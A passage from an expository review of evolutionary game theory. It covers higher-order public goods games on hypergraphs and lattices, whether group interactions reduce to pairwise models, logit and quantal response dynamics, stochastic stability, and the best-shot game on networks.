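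On hypergraphs where every player has the same number of games, their simulations stayed close to these well-mixed results. On scale-free hypergraphs, where a few players (hubs) belong to very many groups, the required r was lower and there were sometimes several intermediate stable states. Contribution took over at a much lower r when the 5 per cent of players who contributed at the start were the hubs than when they were the least connected players. The threshold fell further when the same players were hubs for both pair and three-player games.

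Another structural detail, whether the members of a group are also linked in pairs, can make the jump less sudden. Rao and Huang (2026), in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games*, compared two ways to place groups of three on one network of pairs: on closed triangles, where all three members are also linked in pairs, or at random. When returns diminish, contribution grows gradually in both. When returns increase, most runs with randomly placed groups end near full free-riding or near full contribution, but runs with closed triangles end almost anywhere in between. Rao and Huang explain that closed triangles help small clusters of contributors survive but also stop them from setting off a population-wide cascade.

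Two features of the study limit what it shows about groups. The runs lasted 150,000 single updates, or about 300 per player in a population of 500, so some of the intermediate outcomes may be populations that were still changing. The jump also happens near r = 2.75, where a player gets back 1.375 for each unit contributed to a pair game and so gains by contributing. In the three-player games, with the weight that Rao and Huang gave them, the return is only 0.18 to 0.92, and these games keep contributors from taking over at a lower r.

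### The same onset from encounters between two

Villegas and Meloni took the original model and asked how the share of contributors changes while it is still small. For K = 1 per game, the average change has the form

A₁p + A₂p² − A₃p³

with A₁ = S/2, A₂ = (cδ − b − 3S)/2 and A₃ = (2cδ − b − 2S)/2. Pair games alone (δ = 0) already produce all three terms. Three-player games change the sizes of A₂ and A₃ but do not add a new kind of term. Larger groups add higher powers of p, which have no effect on the behaviour close to the threshold. Chance fluctuations do not depend on the payoffs at all, because the probability that a free-rider copies a contributor and the probability that the contributor copies the free-rider always add up to 1.

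The signs of these coefficients determine the kind of transition. Suppose S, the payoff of a lone contributor, rises slowly from a negative to a positive value while T stays at 1.1 and g at 0.5. At S = 0, A₂ is proportional to 1.1δ − 0.1, which is negative if fewer than one in eleven games have three players. Contributors then appear gradually as S passes zero. If more than one in eleven games have three players, A₂ is positive and contributing becomes more advantageous as more players contribute, so the share of contributors jumps at S = 0. Populations that start above the critical mass can also sustain contribution at somewhat negative S. The onset that Civilini and colleagues found at δ = 1/3 is the edge, at S = −0.1, of the region where they can do so. The point at S = 0 and δ = 1/11, where gradual onset turns into sudden onset, is called the tricritical point. Neither this point nor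 the line S = 0 depends on K.

If groups matter only through A₂ and A₃, then any other process with the same coefficients should have the same onset. Villegas and Meloni built one in which no event involves more than two things at a time. Contributors and free-riders copy each other in pairs with a constant bias of S/2, which in the example favours free-riding. Their encounters also leave behind short-lived traces of three types:

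- When two contributors meet, they leave a trace X. A free-rider who comes across an X may become a contributor.
- When a contributor meets a free-rider, they leave a trace Z, which may turn a contributor into a free-rider.
- When a free-rider comes across an X, a trace Y may appear, which may also turn a contributor into a free-rider.

All traces fade at the same rate. Once creation and fading balance, the amounts of X, Y and Z are p², p²(1 − p) and p(1 − p). A free-rider's chance of coming across an X is thus proportional to p², just like its chance of being in a group with two contributors, so a chain of two-player encounters can replace one three-player encounter. Villegas and Meloni then chose the strength of each trace so that the coefficients match. In the published example, X and Y both need a strength of 0.6δ and Z is unnecessary.

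In simulations with 20,000 players, the contributing state appeared suddenly near δ = 1/3 both on random hypergraphs and in the trace model with a well-mixed population, and the critical mass was the same. As populations grew from 500 to 50,000, the range of starting shares from which either outcome could follow narrowed at the same pace in both. The match in the averages is built in, because the strengths of the traces were chosen to give the same equation. The simulations show that it holds despite chance fluctuations and on a random hypergraph with 20 games per player.

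The resting points match however fast the traces fade, but the paths towards them match only if the traces fade quickly. If the traces that discourage contribution last very long, they can even destabilise the contributing state.

### Different thresholds, same exponents

Villegas and Meloni also make a broader claim about what happens exactly at the threshold of a gradual transition, where many quantities change as powers of time. For example, the chance that a small cluster of contributors survives might fall as time to the power −0.45, which means it is divided by about 2.8 whenever the time is multiplied by ten. Physicists found that systems with very different rules often have the same exponents, which they call universality. A set of systems with the same exponents is a universality class.

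The relevant class is directed percolation. It typically describes processes that, like an infection, spread by contact and can die out but cannot restart by themselves. Theorists expect any gradual transition in such a process to belong to this class if contacts are short-range and the process has no extra symmetry, conservation law, or fixed differences between places. *Is higher-order physics different?* (Villegas and Meloni, 2026) points out that experimenters also measured the exponents of this class at the onset of turbulence in a fluid between moving walls. When players imitate others without exploring, contribution also spreads by contact and cannot return once it is gone.

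In a well-mixed population, directed percolation shares its exponents with some other classes, so a lattice gives a sharper test. Villegas and Meloni used triangular lattices with up to 4,096 players a side, T = 1.1 and K = 1 for summed payoffs. In one version, players had a pair game on every link. In the other, they had only three-player games, one on every small triangle, with g = −0.25. Starting from a single contributor, the researchers searched for the S at which contributors just survive and measured the exponents there:

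| | Pair games | Three-player games | Directed percolation in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest S at which contributors survive | 0.0375 | 0.2624 | depends on the model |
| Fall in the chance that any contributors survive | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.4505 |
| Growth in the average number of contributors | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.2295 |
| Growth in the squared radius of the cluster | 1.135 | 1.134 | 1.1325 |

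The exponents agree with each other and with directed percolation within measurement error, but the thresholds differ by a factor of seven. Both thresholds are above zero, the value in a well-mixed population, so on this lattice contribution can die out even when a lone contributor earns more than it would by free-riding. Clustering probably explains the difference between the two games' thresholds. Copying puts contributors next to one another, and a player beside one other contributor loses 0.25 by contributing in the three-player game but only 0.1 in the pair game. A lone contributor must therefore gain more in the three-player game to offset this loss.

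The lattice test covers only the gradual transition. With g negative, this three-player game is far from the region of sudden onsets that started the dispute, and the test compares it with the ordinary pair game, not with the trace model. Nobody has yet shown on a lattice that a sudden onset from three-player games matches one from pair encounters. The two thresholds were also measured at a single noise level K, and thresholds on lattices generally change with K, unlike those in well-mixed populations.

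### Are groups needed?

Whether a group model reduces to a pair model depends on what one asks of the pair model. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, turns this into a definition. A claim of reducibility has to state which simpler models may compete, what they must reproduce, and how closely. The group model is reducible in that sense if at least one of the permitted models comes close enough. Applied to these games, the test gives different answers to different questions:

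| What the pair model must reproduce | Pair models allowed | Does one succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff in the three-player game | Any sum of pair games | No, unless the payoffs are linear |
| Survival of contributors in a well-mixed population | Pair games with the same T and S | No |
| The sudden onset and the critical mass | Pair encounters that leave traces | Yes, in well-mixed populations |
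| The path towards the stable state | Pair encounters that leave traces | Only if the traces fade quickly |
| Exponents at a gradual onset on the triangular lattice | The ordinary pair game | Yes, within error |
| The threshold on the triangular lattice | The ordinary pair game with the same T | No |

The case for groups rests on the second row. When every pair in a population plays a prisoner's dilemma and everybody ends up free-riding, replacing enough of the pair games with three-player games that have the same T and S allows contributors to survive without punishment, reputation or clusters on a network. Players only need to copy those who earn higher payoffs. Many real joint projects are similar, in that they are worth joining if one other person has joined but not worth starting alone.

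Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli (2026), in *When higher-order interactions matter*, add that a pair model with the same behaviour as a group model is not necessarily simpler, because the information about groups often reappears in its rules. They cite models of group influence that have an exact pairwise version, but its link weights change whenever anyone in a shared group changes their mind, so using it still requires knowing who is in each group. They also stress that two models can have the same threshold but differ in local patterns or early dynamics, so the scientist has to say which of these matters.

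Pair models can also produce sudden onsets, two stable states and critical masses in many ways, so a sudden onset alone does not show that people interact in groups. Villegas and Meloni list thresholds, memory of past contacts and other nonlinear responses among these ways. Pérez-Reche agrees and calls the transition found by Civilini and colleagues "non-diagnostic", though he notes that they did not set out to test it against a whole class of pair models. In their general article, Villegas and Meloni go further and say they know of no comparison with a suitable pair model that has yet favoured groups. They would count group play as new collective behaviour only if it added a large-scale feature that pair models lack, such as an additional symmetry or conservation law, and not if it only moved a threshold.

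That is a reasonable standard for physicists who want to classify transitions, but a poor one for anyone who wants to know whether contribution will survive in a given population. Two populations can belong to the same universality class even though one is full of contributors and the other has none. Survival depends on a threshold, which on the triangular lattice was seven times higher in three-player games. In the original model, the share of three-player games determines whether contributors survive at all.

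The trace model also reproduces more than it explains. Villegas and Meloni describe the traces as a short memory, but a free-rider can respond to an X left by two contributors it never met, so the traces work more like rumours circulating in the population. Players also earn nothing from the traces. A free-rider in the three-player game switches because contributors around it earn more, whereas in the trace model it switches because the modeller made X cause the switch, at a strength copied from the group game. Villegas and Meloni ask elsewhere that such comparisons use similar resources on both sides, and they accept that a formal reduction is worth little if it needs memory and many hidden variables, though three types of trace are not many. The model still supports their narrower conclusion, that a sudden onset is no evidence of groups, much better than it supports the idea that groups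 add nothing to the explanation.

We cannot tell which mechanism operates in a real population by observing the share of contributors, because both models predict the same curve. Villegas and Meloni suggest interventions that separate meeting several people at once from remembering several meetings. For instance, an experimenter could keep the number of meetings fixed and make past encounters harder to remember or hear about. This weakens X and moves the onset in the trace model, but it should change nothing in a true three-player game, where the payoff depends only on who is in the group at that moment.

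## Noisy best response in an all-or-nothing public good

Players who follow the logit rule compare their own two options instead of copying a neighbour. This makes the network almost irrelevant for a linear good, but group size becomes decisive if the good needs everybody's contribution.

### The linear game: nobody reacts to the neighbours

In the linear game, a logit player loses the same amount by contributing whatever the others do. In the overlapping groups of five on the square lattice, with r = 3, a player loses 0.4 in each of five groups, or 2 in all, and so contributes with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12, at K = 1. With four pair games at the same normalised return of 0.6, the loss would be 1.6 and the probability 0.17, a difference due only to the number of games.

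So the players choose independently. Among 10,000 players in groups of five, about 1,200 contribute at any moment, with no more clustering than chance produces. The figure is the same on any other network where each player belongs to the same number of groups of the same size. Unlike imitators on this lattice, logit players have no threshold in r. At K = 1 they contribute with probability 0.38 at r = 4.5, 0.50 at r = 5 and 0.62 at r = 5.5.

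Economists have used this kind of error to explain a standard laboratory result, that people contribute to linear public goods even when free-riding pays more. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, let each player give any part of an endowment to the group. The probability of giving an amount falls exponentially with the money the player loses by giving it. Average contributions rise with the noise and with the normalised return, because a higher return reduces the loss from contributing, but they do not depend on group size. When contributing loses money, the average lies between zero and half the endowment, which is what completely random choice would give.

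The data fit neither limit. In the experiments that Anderson and colleagues analysed, with a normalised return of 0.3, average contributions were 6 per cent in groups of four, 23 per cent in groups of ten and 58 per cent in groups of 40. The researchers therefore added altruism to the model and estimated that players valued a dollar earned by another member at about 7 cents. Giving a dollar would then feel like losing 64 cents in a group of four but gaining 8 cents in a group of 40, where 39 other people benefit. This explanation is incomplete, because group size had no such effect when the return was 0.75. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, likewise attributed excess contributions to a mixture of random variation and a few altruists. This kind of altruism makes contributions depend on group size, but a player's choice still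 does not depend on what the others choose, so players' positions on the network have no effect.

### A good that needs everybody

Suppose a good is worth V to each of G people, contributing costs k, and the good is provided only if all G contribute. Contributors get no refund if it fails. A player gains V − k by contributing if everyone else contributes, and loses k otherwise. If V is greater than k, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one where everyone contributes and one where no one does, and everyone prefers the first.

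This game has a potential:

Φ = V × (1 if all G contribute, otherwise 0) − k × (number of contributors)

A player who completes the group raises Φ by V − k, and a player who contributes in vain lowers it by k, exactly as their own payoffs change. With k = 1 and V = 2.5, the potential and the total earnings of the group are:

| Number of contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential, group of two | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | |
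| Total earnings, group of two | 0 | −1 | 3 | |
| Potential, group of three | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Total earnings, group of three | 0 | −1 | −2 | 4.5 |

Total earnings include the value V of the good once for each of the G members, but the potential includes it only once, because the player who completes the group considers only their own V. Both include every member's cost k. Full contribution therefore has potential V − Gk, and universal free-riding has potential zero. Logit play with vanishing errors selects full contribution only when V exceeds Gk, although full contribution is an equilibrium, and better for everyone, whenever V exceeds k.

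The same condition follows from adding up the losses from the mistakes needed to move between the two equilibria. Moving from free-riding to full contribution takes mistakes by G − 1 players, each of whom loses k, after which the last player gains by contributing. Moving back takes a mistake by one player, who loses V − k, after which everyone else is better off not contributing. Full contribution is therefore harder to leave than free-riding if V − k > (G − 1)k, which simplifies to V > Gk. Under uniform error, only the number of mistakes matters. In a single group of three or more, uniform errors select free-riding however valuable the good is, because one mistake ends full contribution and G − 1 are needed to restore it. In a single pair, each move takes one mistake, so uniform errors select neither equilibrium.

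*An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) provides laboratory evidence for the logit condition from a close relative of this game, in which each player earns the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own effort. If effort can only be 0 or 1, this is the all-or-nothing good with V = 1 and k = c, and the potential is highest at full effort only if the number of players times c is below 1. Students could choose any effort from 110 to 170. In pairs with changing partners, average effort began near the middle of the range in every session. By the last three of ten rounds, it had risen to 159 when c was 1/4 and fallen to 126 when c was 3/4. The equilibria are the same at both costs, so a theory based only on which replies are best predicts no difference. In groups of three, effort rose at c = 1/10 and fell at c = 1/2, as the condition predicts, and an error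 rate estimated from the pairs predicted the groups' behavior fairly well.

Goeree and Holt tested the effect of group size only indirectly, because they did not run pairs and groups of three at the same cost. But their condition may explain a result Knez and Camerer found in 1994 at c = 1/2, that coordination worsened most when a group grew from two people to three. At that cost, the number of players times c is 1 for two people and 1.5 for three. Knez and Camerer had offered a different explanation, that adding a third person forces everyone to guess what the others believe about each other.

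### Pairs on links and triples on triangles

On the triangular lattice, each player has six neighbours and belongs to six small triangles. Players can therefore play the game in pairs on every link or in threes on every triangle, and each takes part in six games either way. Suppose k = 1, V = 2.5, and each player makes the same choice in all six games. If everyone contributes, everyone earns 6 × 1.5 = 9 in both versions.

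As the error rate goes to zero, players nevertheless settle on full contribution in pairs and on free-riding in triples. Free-riding has a potential of zero. The network has three links per player, so with pairs the potential of full contribution is 3 × (2.5 − 2) = 1.5 per player. It has two triangles per player, so with triples the potential of full contribution is 2 × (2.5 − 3) = −1 per player. The network, the number of games each player plays and the rewards of full contribution are the same in both cases.

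Each group adds at most the larger of V − Gk and zero to the total potential. Either full contribution or universal free-riding reaches that maximum in every group, so no mixture of contributors and free-riders can have a higher potential. Full contribution therefore has the highest potential when V > Gk, on any network whose groups all have the same size G. On the square lattice, with a group centred on each player, V has to exceed 5k, compared with 2k for pairs. On networks with hubs, groups differ in size. Full contribution then has a higher potential than universal free-riding if V exceeds k times the average group size, but a state in which only some players contribute may have a higher potential than either.

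The shape of the network affects how the population reaches the selected state. Suppose a straight border separates contributors from free-riders on the triangular lattice. In the pair version, a free-rider at the border has two contributing neighbours and would lose 6 − 5 = 1 by contributing. If one contributes by mistake, the next free-rider along the border has three contributing neighbours and gains 1.5 by joining, so a single mistake can add a whole row of contributors. In the triple version, a contributor at the border belongs to three complete triangles and would lose 1.5 by leaving. If one leaves by mistake, the next contributor has only two complete triangles and gains 1 by leaving too, so a single mistake can remove a row.

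Without mistakes neither border moves, and the pair version has many stable mixtures. Seven contributors in a hexagon, for example, do not change, because each has at least three contributing neighbours and no free-rider touches more than two of them. In *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, Dall'Asta (2021) studied how players get stuck in this way in a general pairwise model, where people adopt an action if a large enough share of their neighbours has done so. The pair version is the special case in which that share is k/V, here 0.4. Dall'Asta found that full coordination can be stochastically stable while players who make few errors, or who learn with a long memory, stay stuck in equilibria with little coordination. The number of such equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players.

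Small errors move the population out of free-riding, and on a lattice they can do so locally. Suppose that everybody free-rides in the pair version and a cluster of contributors grows one member at a time. On the easiest path, the potential falls at most 14 below its starting value, when there are nine contributors, regardless of lattice size. At K = 1, that state is about 1.2 million times less likely at a given place than the undisturbed state, so a lattice of a million players should not need long to produce one. If players instead had random partners from the whole population, errors would have to convert about 40 per cent of them, and the potential would fall by 1.2 per player, or 12,000 in a population of 10,000. Ellison showed in 1993 that local interaction shortens the wait for the selected outcome, as Maruta and Okada (2006) note in *Multiple Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination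 Games*.

### Quantal response equilibrium and the critical mass

A quantal response equilibrium leaves out clusters altogether. Each player knows only the probability p with which any other player contributes, and treats the others' choices as independent. For six all-or-nothing games in groups of G, a symmetric equilibrium solves

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−6(V × p^(G − 1) − k)/K])

With V = 2.5 and k = K = 1, there are three solutions for each group size:

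| | Nearly everyone free-rides | Critical mass | Nearly everyone contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.9999 |
| Triples | 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.9999 |

The middle solution is unstable. If p is slightly above it, the logit rule raises p further, and if p is slightly below it, the rule lowers p further. The middle solution is therefore the critical mass for a population that meets at random. In triples, two thirds of the players must be contributing before contribution spreads, because a player's contribution is useful only if the other two also contribute, which happens with probability p².

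The high solution is almost the same for pairs and triples, so the equilibrium concept on its own gives no hint that vanishing errors select contribution in one and free-riding in the other. McKelvey and Palfrey's selection method does choose between them. It starts at very large K, where everybody contributes with probability one half, and follows the equilibrium as K falls. If contributing pays when everybody else tosses a coin, p rises towards 1, and otherwise it falls towards 0. The condition for contribution is V/2^(G − 1) > k. For triples this gives V > 4k, which is stricter than the potential's V > 3k, and the gap widens quickly with group size. With k = 1, contribution requires:

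| Group size | To be an equilibrium | Highest potential (vanishing logit errors) | Following the quantal response equilibrium from high noise | Uniform errors, one isolated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | V > 1 | V > 2 | V > 2 | tie |
| 3 | V > 1 | V > 3 | V > 4 | never selected |
| 5 | V > 1 | V > 5 | V > 16 | never selected |

The two logit methods agree only for pairs. In larger groups, players who randomize independently almost never all contribute at once, but players who respond to their neighbours' actual choices can reach full contribution step by step.

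On an irregular network, players with more neighbours contribute with different probabilities, so a quantal response equilibrium needs one equation for each player. Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov (2019), in *Quantal Response Equilibria in Binary Choice Games on Graphs*, wrote down these equations for pairwise games on any network and with any distribution of errors. They then approximated a random network by averaging over who is linked to whom, and found the noise at which several equilibria merge into one. Applied to the pair version at V = 2k, where neither action has an advantage, their condition with logit errors is

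K = (V/4) × (average of the squared number of neighbours) / (average number of neighbours)

When V = 2 and every player has four neighbours, the equilibria merge at K = 2. In a network with the same average number of neighbours but enough hubs to make the ratio 20, they merge at K = 10. Conventions can survive much more noise in networks with hubs, partly because a player with many games has more to lose from a mistake.

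This approximation overstates how robust conventions are on lattices. On the triangular lattice with V = 2, it predicts that conventions last until noise reaches K = 3, whereas the exact solution of the equivalent model in physics, the Ising model of magnetism, gives K = 1.82. Between these noise levels, the quantal response equations still have one solution with many contributors and one with few, but in a large lattice population the share of contributors settles at one half. The error arises because the equations leave out the way neighbours' mistakes reinforce one another.

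### Small errors and vanishing errors

Stochastic stability describes a population of fixed size as the error rate goes to zero. A real population is more likely to be large and to make mistakes at a small, constant rate. *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games* (Miękisz, 2004) uses three-player games on the triangles of the triangular lattice to show that behavior in these two cases can differ.

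In the Gibbs distribution, the long-run probability of a state is proportional to exp(Φ/K). When two states differ only in one player's choice, the logit rule makes the move towards the state that player prefers exp(d/K) times as likely as the move back, where d is both the player's gain and the difference in the potential Φ. If the states have Gibbs probabilities, moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent, and the distribution does not change. Blume first described this for games, according to *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015).

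The disagreement appears where the two uniform states have equal potential, which for the all-or-nothing good in triples is at V = 3k. As K goes to zero with the population fixed, the population spends half of its time at full contribution and half at full free-riding, so both states are stochastically stable. But a player who makes a mistake loses more payoff at full contribution than at full free-riding. With k = 1, a lone free-rider among contributors loses 6 × 2 = 12, while a lone contributor among free-riders loses only 6. Mistakes are therefore much more common around full free-riding, and the slightly disturbed states they produce add to the time the population spends near it.

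This hardly matters in a small population, but the number of possible slips grows with the number of players. With 1,000 players at K = 1, a free-riding population contains 2.5 mistaken contributors on average, while a contributing population contains only 0.006 mistaken free-riders. In the Gibbs distribution, the players are therefore near full free-riding 92 per cent of the time. At K = 0.5 the split between the two states is almost exactly even, and free-riding would reach 92 per cent again only with about 400,000 players. Miękisz calls the favoured state low-noise ensemble stable. At any small fixed noise, almost everyone in a large enough population plays as in that state.

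The effect also shifts the threshold at fixed noise. A large population keeps free-riding when V is slightly above 3, even though contribution is selected there as errors vanish. This range is narrow: a low-noise approximation puts its upper end at about 3.001 for K = 1 and 3.05 for K = 2. The difference between the two kinds of stability therefore matters in principle, but for this good it would be hard to detect unless the benefit were almost exactly three times the cost.

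Pairs show no such disagreement. At V = 2k, a lone free-rider among contributors and a lone contributor among free-riders both lose 6k, and the two states are mirror images. The threshold stays at V = 2k while the noise is low enough for two states to exist. The same is true of any three-player, two-strategy game that reduces to pair games. In such a game, the gain from choosing an action rises by equal steps with the number of others who choose it. The two uniform states have equal potential only if the gains are −a, 0 and a for zero, one and two others, and then a single mistake loses the same payoff in both states. In two-strategy games like these, the disagreement therefore requires payoffs that cannot be split into pairs. Pair games with more strategies can show it too, as in the three-strategy examples in Miękisz's lecture notes *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*.

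### Games without a potential

All of these results rely on players considering every group they belong to. Miękisz also considered players on a ring who each look only at the game they play with their left and right neighbours. A player's choice then changes the neighbours' payoffs in games that the player ignores, and the game on the whole ring has no potential even though each three-player game has one.

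In his example, players earn less when everyone follows convention A than when everyone follows convention B, but a player with one neighbour on each convention does slightly better with A. Suppose that a single deviation loses 2 in a uniform A population and 3 in a uniform B population, and that a player between an A and a B gains 0.1 by choosing A. Leaving B takes one mistake that loses 3, after which A spreads around the ring without further mistakes. Leaving A takes one mistake that loses 2 and then n − 2 mistakes that each lose 0.1, where n is the number of players, so the total loss is 2 + 0.1(n − 2). Vanishing logit errors therefore select B if there are fewer than 12 players and A if there are more. Uniform errors always select A, because leaving B takes one mistake while leaving A takes mistakes by about half of the players.

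The all-or-nothing good behaves differently on the ring, but which outcome is selected again depends on the type of error and the number of players. One mistake, which loses the player V − k, destroys full contribution, because each neighbour then sees an incomplete group and leaves. Starting from free-riding, every second player has to contribute by mistake, losing k each, before the players in between join willingly. With k = 1 and V = 5, vanishing logit errors select contribution on a ring of six, where the three mistakes needed to reach it lose 3 in total and the one that destroys it loses 4. On a ring of ten, reaching contribution takes five mistakes with a total loss of 5, so free-riding is selected. Uniform errors select free-riding on both rings. If the players also counted the games centred on their two neighbours, the game would again have a potential, and with V above 3k logit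 errors would select contribution on a ring of any length.

The game also loses its potential function when players value the good differently. If the differences are small, *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that the potential function of a nearby game still approximately describes the long-run behaviour of logit players. Large differences can reverse the outcome. *When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel?* (2006) analyses goods that need m contributors out of n, with noisy responses, and finds that adding one more possible contributor can destabilise a successful team.

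For example, suppose three people each value a good at 4 and pay 1 to contribute, and the good needs three contributors. Starting the team takes two mistakes, each with a loss of 1, and ending it takes one mistake with a loss of 3, so vanishing logit errors select provision. Now suppose there is also a fourth person, who values the good at 0.6 and pays 0.5 to contribute. If this person contributes by mistake, losing 0.5, one of the original three is no longer needed and may stop contributing. The fourth person then loses only 0.1 by leaving, after which the others can stop without another mistake. The losses from these two mistakes total 0.6. Starting a team again takes two mistakes with a combined loss of at least 1.5, so errors now select failure, although nobody has to contribute more than before.

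Selection by potential assumes that players revise one at a time, and the outcome can change when they revise together. Penna (2018), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, let any subset of players revise at once in a game where each player wants the least crowded of several machines. All the players can then move to the same empty machine together, and states with everyone on one machine become stochastically stable even though they are not equilibria. Simultaneous revision makes no difference in a single all-or-nothing group, because the same mistakes are still needed and are just as unlikely.

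What players remember can also matter. Maruta and Okada studied groups in which one of two policies takes effect only if everyone chooses it. Their players respond to a sample of past rounds and occasionally make uniform errors. With four or more players, both policies are stochastically stable for a range of payoffs, even if everybody prefers the same one. In an earlier model by Kim, where players meet at random within one population, errors select the better policy. Maruta and Okada attribute the difference to the variety of situations a player may face. A sample of past rounds can contain mixtures of choices that random meetings in a single population would never produce, and in a large unanimity group many of these mixtures leave a player indifferent between the two policies.

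## The best-shot game: one contributor in the neighbourhood is enough

In the best-shot game, a good is worth V to every player who contributes or has at least one contributing neighbour. A contributor pays a cost c smaller than V, and further contributors add nothing. A player therefore does best to contribute if no neighbour does, and to free-ride otherwise. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the game in 1983 for a single group, and others later extended it to networks. It suits things that people can share with their neighbours, such as a tool or the results of trying a new fertiliser.

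In the best-shot game, players want to differ from their neighbours, whereas with an all-or-nothing good they want to match the rest of their group. Errors therefore select among many patterns of who contributes, rather than between everyone contributing and no one contributing.

### Who contributes in equilibrium

In equilibrium, no two contributors are neighbours, because either could save c by stopping. Every free-rider has a contributing neighbour, because otherwise the free-rider would gain V − c by starting. The contributors therefore form a maximal independent set, which is independent because no link joins two members and maximal because adding anyone else would create such a link. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) point out in *Games Played on Networks* that the equilibria of the best-shot game are exactly these sets.

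Boncinelli and Pin (2010), in *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game*, give the example of five commuters. Ann and Eve are each friends with Bob, Cindy and Dan, and there are no other friendships. Everyone would give a friend a lift, and nobody drives if a friend is driving. In equilibrium, either Ann and Eve drive, or Bob, Cindy and Dan do. Everybody gets to work either way, with two cars in the first case and three in the second.

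Larger networks have many more equilibria. On one network of 20 players with four neighbours each, Boncinelli and Pin counted 132:

| Contributors | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria | 1 | 17 | 81 | 32 | 1 |

All 20 players receive V in each of these equilibria, so total earnings are 20V minus c for each contributor. The equilibrium with four contributors is the best for the group, and the one with eight has twice the total contribution cost. The range is wider on the square lattice, where half of the players contribute if the contributors occupy the black squares of a chessboard, and a fifth contribute if the contributors sit a knight's move apart, so that each serves itself and four others without overlap.

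Without errors, play settles quickly when players revise one at a time. A player starts contributing only when no neighbour contributes, and no neighbour will start while that player contributes, so the player never has a reason to stop. Each player therefore changes at most twice, and the order of revisions determines which equilibrium they reach. Boncinelli and Pin prove that play also settles when several players revise at once, as long as each sometimes keeps its old choice.

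### Breakdowns and needless contributions

Players in an equilibrium can make two kinds of mistake. A contributor may stop contributing even though no neighbour contributes, as when a car breaks down. A free-rider may start contributing even though a neighbour already does, as when Bob forgets that Ann has offered him a lift and takes his own car.

Suppose that nothing goes wrong except breakdowns, and that Ann and Eve are the drivers. If Ann's car fails, Bob, Cindy and Dan can still ride with Eve, so they leave their cars at home and Ann waits for the repair. The other three start driving only if Eve's car fails too. Leaving the three-car equilibrium takes three breakdowns, because Ann and Eve get a lift as long as one of the three can drive. If each car fails on one day in a hundred, two given cars fail together on one day in 10,000 and three on one day in a million. In the long run, the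 friends therefore spend roughly a hundred times as long in the three-car equilibrium as in the two-car one, even though three cars are more wasteful.

With more than two equilibria, the population can pass through some on its way to others, so the calculation has to include indirect routes. Boncinelli and Pin use the standard method. The resistance from one equilibrium to another is the fewest mistakes that can move the population from the first to the second. For each equilibrium, one considers all the trees of arrows in which every other equilibrium has one outgoing arrow and all the arrows eventually lead to the chosen one. The lowest total resistance of any such tree is the chosen equilibrium's stochastic potential. The equilibria with the lowest stochastic potential are stochastically stable. Stochastic potential is unrelated to the potential function of a game.

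Suppose now that Bob knows Ann, Cindy and Dan, that Cindy also knows Eve, and that there are no other friendships. This network has three equilibria. The table gives the number of breakdowns needed to move between them:

| | To Bob and Eve | To Ann, Dan and Eve | To Ann, Cindy and Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Bob and Eve | | 1 | 2 |
| From Ann, Dan and Eve | 2 | | 1 |
| From Ann, Cindy and Dan | 3 | 1 | |
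| Stochastic potential | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The tree that reaches the Bob and Eve equilibrium with the fewest mistakes starts at the Ann, Cindy and Dan equilibrium and passes through the Ann, Dan and Eve equilibrium. It takes 1 + 2 = 3 mistakes. The other two equilibria each have a tree that takes 2, so they are stochastically stable and the Bob and Eve equilibrium is not.

Every entry in the table is the number of people who drive in the old equilibrium but not in the new one. The same count gives the resistance on any network if only contributors make mistakes. A contributor whose car works keeps driving unless a friend starts to, and no friend will start while that contributor drives, so each person who stops must have their own breakdown. If they all break down together, the new contributors have no friends still driving and can all start. The resistance from one equilibrium to another therefore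 exceeds the resistance back by the number of contributors in the first minus the number in the second.

Boncinelli and Pin use this to compare whole trees. They start with the tree that has the lowest total among those leading to one equilibrium, and reverse the arrows on the path that connects a second equilibrium to it. This gives a tree leading to the second equilibrium, whose total is lower by the number of extra contributors in that equilibrium. If only contributors err, the stochastically stable equilibria are therefore those with the most contributors. Of the 132 equilibria on the 20-player network, only the one with eight contributors is stochastically stable.

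Mistakes that always remove a contributor lead to as many contributors as possible, because several people may step in for one. When Bob's car fails, both Ann and Dan have to drive, and Bob will not drive again until both of their cars fail.

If only free-riders err, mistakes don't rule out any equilibrium. Suppose a player who contributes in the target equilibrium but not in the current one starts contributing by mistake. Their contributing neighbours stop, and anyone left without a contributor starts. The player and all of their neighbours now act as they do in the target equilibrium, and later steps of the same kind do not disturb them. The population can therefore move from any equilibrium to any other through a chain of equilibria, with one mistake per step. On the 20-player network, each of the 132 equilibria is the root of a tree of 131 arrows, each with a resistance of 1, so all of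 them are stochastically stable.

In general both mistakes occur, and Boncinelli and Pin let contributors err with probability ε and free-riders with probability ε^m. If m = 2 and contributors err once in 100 choices, free-riders err once in 10,000, so one needless contribution is as rare as two simultaneous breakdowns. In the car-sharing example, leaving the two-car equilibrium takes either two breakdowns or one needless drive by Bob, Cindy or Dan, so the resistance from two cars to three is the smaller of 2 and m. The resistance from three cars to two is the smaller of 3 and m. Both equilibria survive if m is at most 2; otherwise only the three-car equilibrium does.

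Boncinelli and Pin prove that, on every network, all equilibria survive if m is at most 1, which includes uniform error, and only those with the most contributors survive if m is at least the largest number of neighbours any player has. Between these values, which equilibria survive depends on the network.

Under the logit rule, the payoffs fix m. A contributor whom nobody else serves loses V − c by stopping, and a free-rider loses c by starting needlessly. Logit errors become exponentially rarer as the loss grows, so m is the ratio of the second loss to the first:

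m = c/(V − c)

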